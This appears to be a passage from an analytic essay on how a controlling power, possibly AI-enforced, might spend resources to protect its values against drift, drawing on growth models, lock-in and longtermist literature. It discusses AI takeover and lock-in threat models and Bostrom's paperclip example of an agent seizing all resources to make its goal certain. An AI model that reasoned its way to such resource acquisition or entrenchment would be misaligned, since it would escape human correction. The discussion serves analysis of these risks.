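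Whether a controlling coalition keeps to its original plan or replans every year could decide whether its values survive. Suppose it has two members, one with a discount rate of 1 per cent and the other with a rate of one in a million. They share the same stream of value, and the coalition initially gives each member's whole future equal weight. With k = 1,000, it should at first tolerate a hazard of one in 200,000 per year. If it keeps to its original plan, the impatient member's concerns soon fade, and after 1,000 years the tolerated hazard is below two in a billion. The coalition then has a 99.8 per cent chance of keeping its values for a million years. If it instead replans every year with the original weights, the hazard stays at about one in 110,000, and its chance of keeping its values that long is roughly 0.01 per cent.

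The members could do even better if they could divide their resources differently over time. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) show in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* that an efficient group gives impatient members more at first and patient members more later. The group's discount rate is a weighted average of the members' rates, with more weight on members who are more willing to let their consumption fluctuate. People usually become more willing as they get richer, so the group's rate falls as resources move to patient members. In one example, with members who discount at 5 and 20 per cent and accept large fluctuations, the group's rate drops from near 20 to near 5 per cent after about nine years.

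The patient member of the controlling coalition could use this difference to make the coalition more stable. It could offer the impatient member all the coalition's resources for the first 1,000 years, apart from the 1.6 per cent needed for strong protection, in return for everything afterwards. The impatient member would get about 99 per cent of what it could have had by ruling alone, and the patient member would get about 99.9 per cent.

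The difficulty is making the impatient member keep the bargain. After 1,000 years, it will care about the following century as much as it now cares about this one, and it will want to keep the resources. Gollier and Zeckhauser avoid the problem by assuming that everyone can commit to a plan at the start. A real coalition would need AI systems or some other institution strong enough to enforce the handover.

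### Rulers who care only about their own lifetimes

Suppose a ruler who cares only about his own lifetime expects to live another 30 years, values each of those years equally, and would lose everything he cares about if the government's values drifted. By the earlier 2/k result, he should accept a total drift risk of about 0.2 per cent over the 30 years, or about one in 15,000 per year. If his successors kept the protection at that level, the government's values would have a 50 per cent chance of lasting about 10,000 years, although he cared only about the first 30.

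Longer lives would increase this effect. *AGI and Lock-In* notes that new biotechnologies might greatly extend human lifespans, which would give rulers more of a selfish reason to invest in stability. With 1,000 years left, the same ruler should tolerate an annual risk of only about one in 500,000, and his successors would have an even chance of keeping that government's values for about 350,000 years. If he didn't age but had an unavoidable one in 1,000 chance of dying each year, he should choose the same protection as a controller with a time preference of 0.1 per cent.

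Successors may not inherit all of this protection. Ramsey found that someone with a limited life saves less than a community that lives forever and, if he lives long enough, may save at first and spend freely later. A selfish ruler has a similar reason to let his precautions lapse as he nears death. Expensive fixed investments, such as a system for vetting AI officials, are more likely to survive him than anything that requires yearly spending.

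Even if a ruler's guards and surveillance outlast him, they may do little for his values, because a successor could use them for quite different ends.

A dynasty faces another problem if patience varies from one ruler to the next, as it does among Andolfatto and Redekop's heirs. Suppose nine-tenths of its rulers have a rate of one in a million and the rest have a rate of 1 per cent. With k = 1,000, the impatient tenth would tolerate a hazard about 10,000 times as high as the others would, and so would cause nearly all the risk. The dynasty's average hazard would be about one in a million per year, the same as if every ruler had a rate of 0.1 per cent. A patient founder would therefore have good reason to stop heirs from reducing protection.

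## How satiable and insatiable values change the answer

Two equally patient controllers may still want very different amounts of protection, because the resources that protection uses up may matter more to one than to the other. One might want a comfortable life for ten billion people and have no use for a second galaxy, while the other might want as many happy lives as physics allows. Finnveden expected both to refuse the storage offer, the first because it would lose little by refusing and the second because most of what it wants is still to come. The calculations so far have assumed the second kind of controller, for which value is proportional to resources.

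### The storage offer when values level off

Values can have diminishing returns in different ways. With logarithmic values, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of value, so more resources always help, but each extra unit adds less. Other values have a ceiling, such as 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x measures resources in units of the controller's needs. At x = 1 the controller gets 63 per cent of the maximum yearly value, and at x = 10 it gets 99.995 per cent.

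Suppose that half of all expected value falls before the offer ends (φ = 0.5) and that a later drift would destroy everything (q = 0). The controller should then accept any drift risk smaller than the proportional gain in near-term value. For example, suppose a controller has logarithmic values and a million times the storage that bare subsistence requires. Ten times as much storage would increase its near-term value by a sixth (ln 10⁷ / ln 10⁶ ≈ 1.17), so it should accept a drift risk of up to about 17 per cent.

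| Values | Resource elasticity (ε) | Storage offer: largest risk | Tolerated hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1 | Any | 1 in 100,000 |
| Logarithmic, at a million times subsistence | 0.072 | 17% | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 1 − e⁻ˣ, at x = 1 | 0.58 | 58% | 1 in 170,000 |
| 1 − e⁻ˣ, at x = 10 | 0.00045 | 0.0045% | 1 in 220 million |

The last two controllers have the same values and differ only in wealth. The one that is ten times richer should accept only about a 13,000th of the risk that the other should, so its wealth relative to its needs makes it cautious. It should accept the same risk even if the offer multiplied its storage by a million, because it has only 0.0045 per cent of a year's possible value left to gain.

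The last column uses the earlier spending formula, in which the tolerated hazard is proportional to ε, with k = 1,000 and a time preference of 1 per cent a year. Under these assumptions, a controller with proportional values has a 0.0045 per cent chance of keeping them for a million years, compared with 99.5 per cent for the satiated controller in the last row. Both care equally about the distant future, but the satiated controller gives up so little of what it values by using resources for protection that it chooses far more protection. It uses only about 1.5 per cent of its resources for this, compared with 0.7 per cent for the controller with proportional values.

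Satiation matters even more when protection is weak. With k = 20, the patient controller that spends 83 per cent of its resources to protect proportional values for a billion years ends up with about 13 per cent of the value it could have had without drift. A satiated controller that starts at x = 100 should spend 95 per cent of its resources on protection, but it would still get about 97 per cent of its possible value. Wei Dai's worry about losing 99 per cent of the universe's potential value therefore depends on whose values we use to measure the loss. Giving up 99 per cent of *resources* would leave a controller that started at x = 1,000 with x = 10, and so with nearly everything it wanted.

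### When most resources are still to come

A near-term share of one half is very high for a controller that expects to settle space. The controller from the earlier example owns one solar system during a million-year offer and will own ten billion systems for the rest of a billion years. Its limit is roughly the near-term share multiplied by the proportional gain from the extra storage.

With proportional values, the near-term share is so small that the limit is about one in a trillion, as calculated earlier. With satiable values and x = 10 at the start, the near-term share is 0.1 per cent, because later galaxies add almost nothing to the value of a year. But the gain is only 0.0045 per cent, so the limit is about one in 22 million. As Finnveden argued, the two controllers refuse for opposite reasons. In this case, the insatiable one is much more cautious.

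Logarithmic values fall between these cases but give the highest limit of the three. If one system provides a million times subsistence, the gain is a sixth and the near-term share is about 0.04 per cent, which gives a limit of about one in 16,000. The controller can still make some use of the extra storage, and the later galaxies don't completely dominate its plans. Finnveden's two arguments are therefore weakest for a controller that is neither close to satiated nor so insatiable that the far future outweighs everything else. Even so, one in 16,000 falls short of the "non-negligible" risk that Trammell had in mind.

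### What the growth models assume

Economists have studied a similar choice between consumption and the risk of extinction. In their standard formula, a single number, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. Value is proportional to consumption when γ = 0 and grows with the logarithm of consumption when γ = 1. When γ is above 1, value has an upper limit, and it approaches that limit faster when γ is higher.

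*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. In Jones's model, they should stop when the annual risk exceeds the growth rate divided by the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. He starts from an estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. The largest acceptable risk is then about 1.7 per cent a year, so people should use the AI at a risk of 1 per cent and shut it down immediately at 2 per cent. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

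If the annual risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the best choice depends heavily on γ. With logarithmic values, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33 per cent chance of extinction in return for 55 times their present consumption. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with 57 per cent more consumption and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, they should accept a 2 per cent chance.

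Jones also considers a one-off choice in which the AI brings infinite consumption at once. With γ = 2, this is worth an extinction risk of up to 7.1 per cent, compared with 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year. The difference is small because value has a ceiling when γ is 2, and people were already approaching it. With γ at or below 1, value has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

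Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a related conclusion about the long run, which they put as "Safety is a luxury." Their planner weighs the benefit of slightly more consumption against the danger it adds. If γ is above 1, that benefit shrinks as people get richer, while the value of civilization approaches a limit, so the planner keeps moving resources into safety. In their main simulation, γ is 1.5, and in the long run the hazard therefore halves each time consumption quadruples. Consumption eventually grows by 0.8 per cent a year, although technology would allow 2 per cent, and the hazard falls by 0.4 per cent a year.

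That fall is fast enough to give civilization a chance of surviving forever. With logarithmic values, the hazard falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, so the total risk grows without limit. With γ below 1, the hazard levels off. Long-run survival is therefore possible in the model only if γ is above 1.

Growth also has to be fast enough. Under the simulation's assumptions, if technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, it must grow faster than t⁵. A controller that settles space at a constant speed gains territory only in proportion to t³. If its resources behaved like technology in the model, it would make itself safer too slowly and eventually suffer a catastrophe. With γ = 3, t³ growth would be enough. But technology in the model adds danger as well as wealth, and extra territory might add much less danger.

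In the model, a satiated planner can also fail if the danger from technology grows faster than safety measures can offset it. People can then avoid a catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's earlier version, describes a similar assumption as contentious and central to the results.

Another objection is much weaker for a single controller. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that countries may spend on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are, so wealth makes them safer only if they can coordinate. The growth models assume that one planner makes all the decisions, which is unrealistic today but accurate for a single controller.

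The controller's own γ is much harder to know. At a million times present American consumption, Jones's starting figures imply an ε of 0.05 if γ is 1 and about one in seven million if γ is 2, so the tolerated hazard would differ by a factor of about 350,000. Nobody has lived at anything near that level of consumption, and household spending choices are weak evidence of how a civilization would value additional galaxies.

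### Where drift differs from extinction

Unlike extinction, many drifts would leave something of value, and satiation affects how much that remainder is worth. Suppose a successor uses 99 per cent of all resources for its own purposes and 1 per cent for the old ones. For a controller with proportional values, q is 0.01. For a satiable controller that had x = 1,000, the remaining 1 per cent gives x = 10, so q is 0.99995. The satiable controller has almost no reason to prevent this drift, even though nearly all resources would go to other purposes.

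Trammell and Aschenbrenner note a similar limit on their argument. Getting richer makes people willing to sacrifice a larger share of consumption to prevent extinction, but not to prevent a disaster that merely cuts consumption by a fixed proportion. A rich, satiable controller should therefore concentrate on preventing drifts that would take away even the small part of its resources that it needs.

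Satiable values also favour dividing control among separate systems. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, but acknowledges that many people think the first is worse. A controller with proportional values would likewise be indifferent between a 10 per cent chance of losing all its solar systems and the certain loss of a tenth of them. A satiable controller that needs only ten solar systems would prefer the certain loss, because losing a tenth of ten billion would barely affect it.

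In the earlier example of systems that drift independently, 63 per cent of the ten billion had drifted after a billion years, but the remaining 3.7 billion would be far more than the satiable controller needs. At the same rate, about 20 loyal systems would be left even after 20 billion years. Because the controller has so many spare systems, it can tolerate a risk of drift in each one that would be ruinous if it had only one system. This works only if the drifted systems neither attack the loyal ones nor do things the controller abhors.

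That second condition may be hard to satisfy, because a controller can be satiable about good things and insatiable about bad ones. Suppose it wants only one solar system of happy people but counts each additional system full of suffering as just as bad as the first. If drift led a successor to fill ten billion systems with suffering, q would be about minus ten billion. The controller's limit for the storage offer at x = 10 and φ = 0.5 would fall from 0.0045 per cent to about one in 220 trillion. Whether harm adds up without bound matters far more here than the relative weight of good and bad. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) tentatively gives bads such as suffering about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. If bads add up no further than goods do, those weights would lower the controller's limit only by a factor of 5 to 11.

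A controller may lose its values too gradually for anyone to date the loss, as they usually could with extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) allows for gradual loss by including the gradual and permanent disempowerment of humanity in existential risk. Greater wealth makes a controller more willing to pay for protection, but only against dangers it recognizes. The paper describes a case where wealth alone wouldn't be enough. If an AI system's values were locked in before anyone realized that consumption raises existential risk, the system might underestimate the danger and spend too little on reducing it.

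### Enough each year, or enough in total

The controllers in the table can be satiated in any given year, but each additional year adds as much value as the last, apart from any time preference. They therefore have little use for ten times the storage, but would give up a lot for more time.

The difference can be large in growth models. With γ = 2 and growth of 10 per cent a year, halving the death rate raises the extinction risk that Jones finds acceptable from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Extra consumption loses value as people consume more, but longer life doesn't lose value in this way, and Jones describes it as "in the same units" as extinction risk. In his simplest example, people who don't discount the future should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan.

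A satiated controller that has no use for other galaxies may still have a strong reason to leave the Solar System, because doing so could let it survive longer. Suppose it can either stay on Earth for a billion years or develop the technology to survive for two billion around other stars. If it has no time preference, it should accept up to a 50 per cent chance of losing everything to gain the second billion years. If it could survive for a trillion years, it should accept up to a 99.9 per cent chance. In the earlier example, it should accept only a 0.0045 per cent chance in return for ten times the storage.

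Other values are satiable in total. A controller might want a certain number of happy lives over the whole of history, and place no value on more. Suppose it would need ten million years to reach that number with its present storage. If it accepts ten times the storage for a million years, it can reach the number in that time. It should therefore accept, whatever the risk of drift afterwards, because refusing would require it to avoid drift for another nine million years. This assumes that a successor would be useless to it and not harmful.

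This is an exception to Finnveden's claim that satiable controllers would refuse. This controller values the extra storage because it can then finish sooner, and once it has finished, it has nothing left to protect. But many aims can't be completed. A government that wants its people to be free will want them to be free next century too, however long they have been free already.

### How certain is enough?

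A controller with a modest goal may still use all the resources it can to make sure it has achieved that goal. Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) with the example of a machine built to make a fixed number of paperclips. Once it has made them, it should still assign a tiny probability to having miscounted or failed in some other way. If its only aim is to make success as likely as possible, it has no better use for its remaining resources than to keep reducing that probability.

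The spending formula gives the same result. When extra resources add nothing to the controller's value, ε and the tolerated hazard are both zero. If such a controller needs 1 per cent of its resources for its aims, it should spend the other 99 per cent on protection. With k = 1,000, that would divide the hazard by about 10⁴³⁰. No real precautions would keep working that well, but the controller would have no reason to stop trying. It would also refuse the storage offer if accepting carried any risk, since it could use the extra storage only for further protection.

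The usual reply is that an agent can be satiable in probability too. It might regard a plan as good enough if it has, say, a 99 per cent chance of success, and have no wish to improve on that. If such a controller faced a 0.2 per cent risk of drift over its whole future, it could accept the storage offer with an added risk of up to about 0.8 per cent, nearly 180 times the limit for the satiated controller in the table. This is the strongest argument for accepting small risks, because it doesn't require impatience, poverty or a short future.

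Such a controller will be indifferent to the offer unless it has some further reason to want the storage. Bostrom raised a similar problem for agents that look only for a good enough plan. A plan that uses a whole galaxy is also good enough, so the agent has no reason to prefer a smaller one. To stop once success is likely enough, it must also want to save resources or limit its effects on the world.

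The 99 per cent has to cover the controller's whole future, because even small risks add up if it accepts them again every century. Even a target that covers the whole future can weaken if the controller keeps resetting it. Suppose it expects to last a billion years and each year allows itself a 1 per cent risk of drift over the time remaining. As that time gets shorter, it can accept a higher annual risk, and by the end the total chance of drift will have been about 19 per cent. To keep the total to 1 per cent, the controller has to count the risks it has already taken towards that limit.

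How many resources a controller frees by accepting a lower chance of keeping its values depends on how well protection works. With k = 1,000 and an unprotected hazard of 1 per cent a year, a 99 per cent chance of keeping its values for a billion years takes about 2.1 per cent of its resources, and an even chance takes 1.6 per cent. With k = 20, an even chance takes 82 per cent and a 90 per cent chance takes 92 per cent, while a 99 per cent chance is out of reach. A controller that wanted a 99 per cent chance would then have to find better methods of protection or accept a lower chance.

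### Bounded and unbounded views

Philosophers make a similar distinction between bounded views, on which the value of an outcome has an upper limit, and unbounded ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider both kinds in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in *Better Futures* about how easily a future could come close to the best achievable. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of a best feasible future, and "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent.

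If a controller has insatiable values that are proportional to resources, a mostly great future requires using half of all resources in the best way, and a near-best one requires nine-tenths. If its values are satiable, with the form 1 − e⁻ˣ and x = 1,000 available, a mostly great future requires only 0.07 per cent of resources and a near-best one 0.23 per cent. The satiable controller could therefore drift until it used most of its resources on waste or vanity, and still do very well by its original values.

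MacAskill also describes a "common-sense utopia", a society much like ours but without its worst problems and with plenty of what people now want. He argues that the step from today's world to this utopia may be tiny compared with the step from there to the best feasible future. A controller that agreed would still have most of its work to do after ending poverty and disease, and would have to protect its values while it did that work. A controller whose values levelled off at the common-sense utopia would by then have nearly everything it wanted.

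A bounded view doesn't always make a controller satiable, because satiability also depends on what the controller's values apply to. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including civilizations the controller will never meet, its own contribution may be too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit. For example, if the controller's entire contribution corresponds to x = 0.01, its ε is 0.995, so it should behave almost exactly as though its values were proportional.

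### Mixed values

Many controllers would probably have both kinds of values. They might want everyone to be safe and healthy, which takes finite resources for a given population, and also want as much knowledge or happiness as possible. The insatiable values may be hard to see at first. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, points out that people with very different moral views agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. As people get enough of these and turn to what they value for its own sake, they will start to favor different futures. So a controller that seems easy to satisfy while its people are poor may want the resources of whole galaxies after they become rich.

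Suppose a controller has 1,000 units of resources and gives equal weight to a satiable aim, whose value is 1 − e⁻ˣ when it receives x units, and an insatiable aim, whose value is proportional to the units it receives. The controller should devote only 0.7 per cent of its resources to the satiable aim and the other 99.3 per cent to the insatiable one. The two aims hardly compete, because that 0.7 per cent is enough to achieve 99.9 per cent of the satiable aim's possible value.

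Protection serves both aims, but nearly all the resources it uses would otherwise go to the insatiable one. The controller's overall ε is therefore about 0.5, and with steady resources it should tolerate half the hazard that a purely insatiable controller would. If the insatiable aim had only 1 per cent of the weight, ε would be about 0.01, and the controller should tolerate about a hundredth of the hazard that a purely insatiable one would.

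Because the controller's resources are expected to grow, it matters how the controller compares the two aims. If they have equal weight when it has the resources of one solar system, the insatiable aim will account for almost all the value once it owns ten billion solar systems. It should then refuse the million-year storage offer at any risk above a few in a trillion. If it instead gives equal weight to each aim's total over the whole future, and x = 10 at the start, the highest risk it should accept is about one in 44 million, mostly because extra storage still slightly benefits the satiable aim.

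Which drifts are worth preventing may also depend on the aim. Suppose a successor would keep everyone safe and healthy but use the remaining galaxies for something the founders thought worthless. This would barely affect the satiable aim, so a controller with only that aim could allow the change. For a controller with both aims, if the insatiable one accounts for half of the future's value, q is about 0.5. Almost all of the loss is to the insatiable aim, so that aim is the controller's reason to keep guarding resources that its other values will never require.

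## Whether investment against drift ends in lock-in

A controller can reach lock-in without deciding to. Each year it chooses how much to invest in protection against drift, and those choices may together settle what civilization pursues for millions of years. Lock-in is a fall in uncertainty about the long run, which can happen gradually, so it may be impossible to say in which year it happened.

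### Lock-in without a date

William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which a government uses each period of stable power to secure a longer one. MacAskill notes that the government may also expand what it protects, at first only keeping itself in power and later fixing particular laws.

Suppose a controller has a 30 per cent chance of losing its values in the first 10 years and, if it keeps them, a 15 per cent chance in the next 20, with the risk continuing to halve each time the period doubles. At the start, the original values have a 51 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. If they survive, this rises to 73 per cent after 10 years, 86 per cent after 30, 93 per cent after 70 and 98 per cent after 310. Historians might date the lock-in as early as the first decade or as late as the fourth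 century, and they would find no single law or meeting that caused it.

The choices that matter most may come before the technology that makes lock-in possible. MacAskill thinks the American Founding Fathers might turn out to have fixed some of their values for an extremely long time. This would happen if the United States won a race to superintelligence and AI systems enforced institutions based on the liberal ideas in its constitution. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a less welcome example, in which a dictator who can secure only a few decades in power is still ruling when AGI arrives.

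Not every controller that invests in protection achieves lock-in. In the earlier calculations with k = 1,000, proportional values last 100,000 years on average if the controller discounts at 1 per cent a year, which is too short to count as lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues. At 0.01 per cent they last 10 million years, which is long enough. The satiated controller with ten times what it needs achieves lock-in even at 1 per cent.

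### Stable states in the long run

When an impatient controller's values drift, each successor in turn has to decide how much to protect its own values. Sooner or later, one may be patient or satiated enough to stop the drift. Tomasik compares this to a golf ball that rolls randomly around a course. It might eventually fall into a hole and then stay there until something knocks it out or destroys the course.

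A little algebra shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a civilization enters a locked-in state at a rate of a per year and leaves it at a rate of b. In the long run, entries and exits balance, so the share of time outside the state multiplied by a equals the share inside multiplied by b. The civilization therefore spends a/(a + b) of its time locked in. If a is one in 10,000 and b is one in a billion, that is 99.999 per cent, even though a civilization outside the state has only about a 1 per cent chance of entering it in any particular century.

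The ratio is informative only if the civilization lasts long enough to reach the balance. With these rates, it has a 63 per cent chance of being locked in after 10,000 years and a 99 per cent chance after 50,000. If a were one in ten billion and b one in a quadrillion, the long-run share would be the same, but the chance of entering lock-in within a billion years would be only about 10 per cent. Tomasik accepts that a civilization may never become locked in, or that something may easily knock it out of lock-in.

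There could also be many sets of values that are hard to leave, and a civilization would spend most of its history under the hardest to leave, whether or not anybody would have chosen them. Suppose it enters a tolerant constitution once every 10,000 years on average, and a rigid tyranny once every 100,000 years. If the constitution lasts 10 million years and the tyranny a billion, the civilization will spend about 91 per cent of the long run under the tyranny.

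The goals that end up being preserved may also be nothing like ours. Tomasik imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails have been getting longer and predicts they always will. He thinks people who expect the recent growth of compassion to continue indefinitely could be making the same mistake. Even if some future civilization preserves its goals, values may drift so far before then that present-day humans would find those goals almost completely alien. He argues that it would be surprising if, out of all the forms of life over billions of years, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted.

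The coincidence would be less surprising if the means of preserving values first appear this century, since no earlier species could have used them. How soon anyone uses them also affects which values last. Suppose a civilization's values change beyond recognition once every 1,000 years on average. If it takes 10,000 years on average to achieve stability, it has only a 9 per cent chance of preserving the values it started with. If a controller achieves stability in 100 years on average, the chance is 91 per cent. A controller that cares which values last, and not just that some do, therefore has a strong reason to achieve stability quickly.

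### Do early choices wash out?

A common objection is that nothing anyone does now, short of causing extinction, will still matter in millions of years. MacAskill replies that technology will remove most of what made the past so changeable. He points to loyal AI institutions, an end to ageing and the absence of rivals, among other possible changes.

Rulers may become able to choose what new people and AI systems want. A dictatorship might then need no secret police, because its subjects would sincerely approve of it. People may also become able to edit their own minds. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence would change his mind, and social pressure might push ordinary people to make themselves similarly certain of the morals of their day. A third possibility is that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could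 keep them. MacAskill thinks that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the other galaxies still within reach.

He also denies that extinction is such a special case. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization. Even if all life on Earth ended, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Extinction would therefore mainly change who lives here. Anyone who thinks this change matters has already accepted that what kind of civilization exists can make a lasting difference.

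MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking power from humanity. This could mean a one-in-three chance that the century settles everything, or near certainty that it settles a modest part. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, he writes that he is "not very confident" that the mechanisms he describes will arrive, though he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over one in three. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. All of these estimates are judgments rather than results from a model.

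The historical evidence supports the claim that rulers will attempt lock-in, but it is poor evidence that they will succeed. MacAskill lists purges to show how often rulers try to entrench their beliefs. In one, the crusade of 1209 to 1229, Pope Innocent III's forces killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but the Church couldn't prevent the Reformation less than two centuries later.

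Tarsney gives the objection a mathematical form in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Suppose an action today changes the state the world will be in a thousand years from now. The change matters until an "exogenous nullifying event", after which the world would be in the same state with or without the change. For example, preventing human extinction stops mattering if a later catastrophe destroys civilization anyway, or if aliens would have arrived to take humanity's place. If such events happen at a constant rate r per year, the change still matters after t years with probability e⁻ʳᵗ.

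His example compares a million-dollar grant for preventing extinction with a grant of the same size for public health in poor countries. He makes deliberately cautious assumptions, including that the first grant lowers the risk of extinction by only two in 100 trillion. The table gives the value of the first grant as a multiple of the second's.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Value if humanity settles space | Time by which 99% of this value arrives | Value if humanity stays on Earth |
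|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 5.6 million years | 0.01 |

The two grants are equally good if a cancelling event happens about once every 7,400 years with space settlement (r = 0.000135), or once every 83 million years without it (r = 0.000000012). Tarsney doesn't estimate the true rate, but he thinks it is probably below one in 100 per year and sees no clear reason to rule out one in 10²⁰. Uncertainty favors the long-term grant, because even a one-in-a-million chance that humanity settles space and r is no higher than one in a million makes that grant about 47 times as good as the other. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such small probabilities decide the matter, and suggests that perhaps people should care about the next thousands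 or millions of years rather than billions.

These figures are for extinction, and Tarsney thinks r may be much higher for reforms of values or institutions, since later generations can undo them or make the same reforms themselves. This is a good reason for a present-day reformer to be modest, but it applies less to a controller. Tarsney treats r as a constant that no one's choices affect, whereas a controller can spend resources to make its values hard to undo. If MacAskill is right about the technology, this spending could lower r enormously.

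But protection can't lower the part of r due to changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose every possible controller would reach the same values after 10,000 years of reflection. Even if those values were then certain to last for a trillion years, neither who had taken power nor what they chose early on would make any difference in the long run.

### Competition before the controller and after it

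Competition could also settle the future in a way that almost nobody would have picked, which Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an "evolutionary future". His main example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. If technology stops advancing, the ways of life that are most competitive at that point could remain dominant indefinitely.

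Assadi argues that humanity can avoid this only with a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a technological advantage for defenders so large that they can ignore their rivals. If civilization survives and keeps control of its AI systems, the chance of an evolutionary future is therefore at least the chance that all three are missing. He gives no figure, but if each has an even chance of being missing when the ones before it are, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. He concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future could dismiss the possibility. But if each instead has about a 78 per cent chance of being present when the ones before it are missing, the minimum falls to 1 per cent.

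A single controller satisfies the first condition by definition, but this only gives it the opportunity to choose. Assadi points out that a world government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for a tiny fraction of the time that Earth remains habitable. Competition may also have changed what people want before the controller takes over. In an extreme case he takes from Bostrom, digital minds competing for work lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't make them more productive. A controller that emerged from that competition might preserve values that nobody today would consider worth having.

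Hanson doubts that any controller will manage this soon. In a 2018 passage that Tomasik quotes, he wrote that we may someday coordinate to overrule the universe's tendency towards value drift, but that we are probably not close enough "to even consider that today". In his 2022 Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality is not enough for stable values. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but people keep changing it and it gradually stops working properly. He also doubts that a single AI system could quickly become powerful enough to take over the world.

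His examples show that a long life does not by itself preserve values. They are weaker evidence about a controller that combines long life with loyal officials, error correction and copies of its founders' minds, because no firm or nation has ever had these. His doubt about a takeover matters a great deal for how likely a controller is, but not for what it would do once in power. Assadi notes his further worry that a world government might decay like an ageing body without competition to keep it efficient. A controller could then keep its goals perfectly but become steadily worse at achieving them.

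Hanson also argues that a power that dominated Earth's civilization would still face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". That is sooner than the modelling that Finnveden and colleagues cite would suggest, but a billion years is still easily long enough to count as lock-in. If every encounter ended the controller's rule, one encounter every billion years would also match the exit rate of one in a billion used above.

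Meeting aliens might not end lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives several reasons why star systems could be easy to defend, including the distances between them, protective clouds of dust, and the defender's ability to threaten to destroy whatever an attacker wants. If they are, the controller could keep its territory and its values, and would lose only the space that the aliens had reached first. If attack is easier than defense, the controller will face competition again. Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the same problems of competition would arise every time two civilizations met, but Assadi leaves this aside.

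The prospect of aliens should make a controller wary of preserving its values by avoiding all change. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global tyranny could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that "Avoid all change" is easier to apply correctly than a rule that permits safe changes. The rule works only if there are no other civilizations. A controller that stopped developing weapons and defences early could keep its values for a billion years, then lose them to the first civilization it met that had continued developing its own weapons and defences.

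### Fixing conclusions or fixing a procedure

MacAskill's discussion of persistent values includes values that contain a procedure for their own revision. A controller might fix its conclusions, for example by decreeing that animals will never have legal rights, or it might fix only a procedure, like the world republic described earlier, which protects its debates and votes and accepts the result. Both controllers would use the same guards, copies and error-correcting codes, and an outside observer could be equally sure that both would last.

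The observer could be much less sure what the second controller will end up doing. If nobody can predict where the debate will lead, the procedure is locked in but the treatment of animals is still open. If reflection reliably leads to one answer, fixing the procedure also settles that answer before the citizens reach it. Lock-in would then prevent very little endorsed change.

A procedure needs some protection from the people who use it. Suppose any generation can abolish free debate by a simple vote, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a panic. Free debate then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. If two generations in a row must vote to abolish it, the chance is about 99 per cent. But the same rule also delays good reforms. If each generation has an even chance of supporting a reform, it will pass after two generations on average when one vote is enough, and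 after six when two in a row are needed. These figures assume that generations decide independently, and the delay would be much longer if each one taught its opinions to the next.

A controller could also fix the conclusions while keeping the procedure intact. If it designs every new citizen to oppose animal rights, it can hold free elections forever and the voters will always reject them. MacAskill worries that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without the convictions of the old, as Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Giving new minds whatever morals prevailed at the time could end that progress even without a dictator. To avoid fixing the conclusions, the controller would have to protect the variety of moral views among voters as well as their right to vote.

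A controller may not want to fix a procedure for reflecting on its values. It will do so only if it already cares more about getting the right answer than about keeping the answer it has. MacAskill allows that a dictator could later give up power or reflect at length on his values, but thinks this unlikely because nobody could make him listen to opposing arguments. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a ruler who suspects that learning what is morally good would change his preferences, and so arranges never to learn it. He is right that reflection threatens his present aims.

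### Keeping bad values out and keeping errors in

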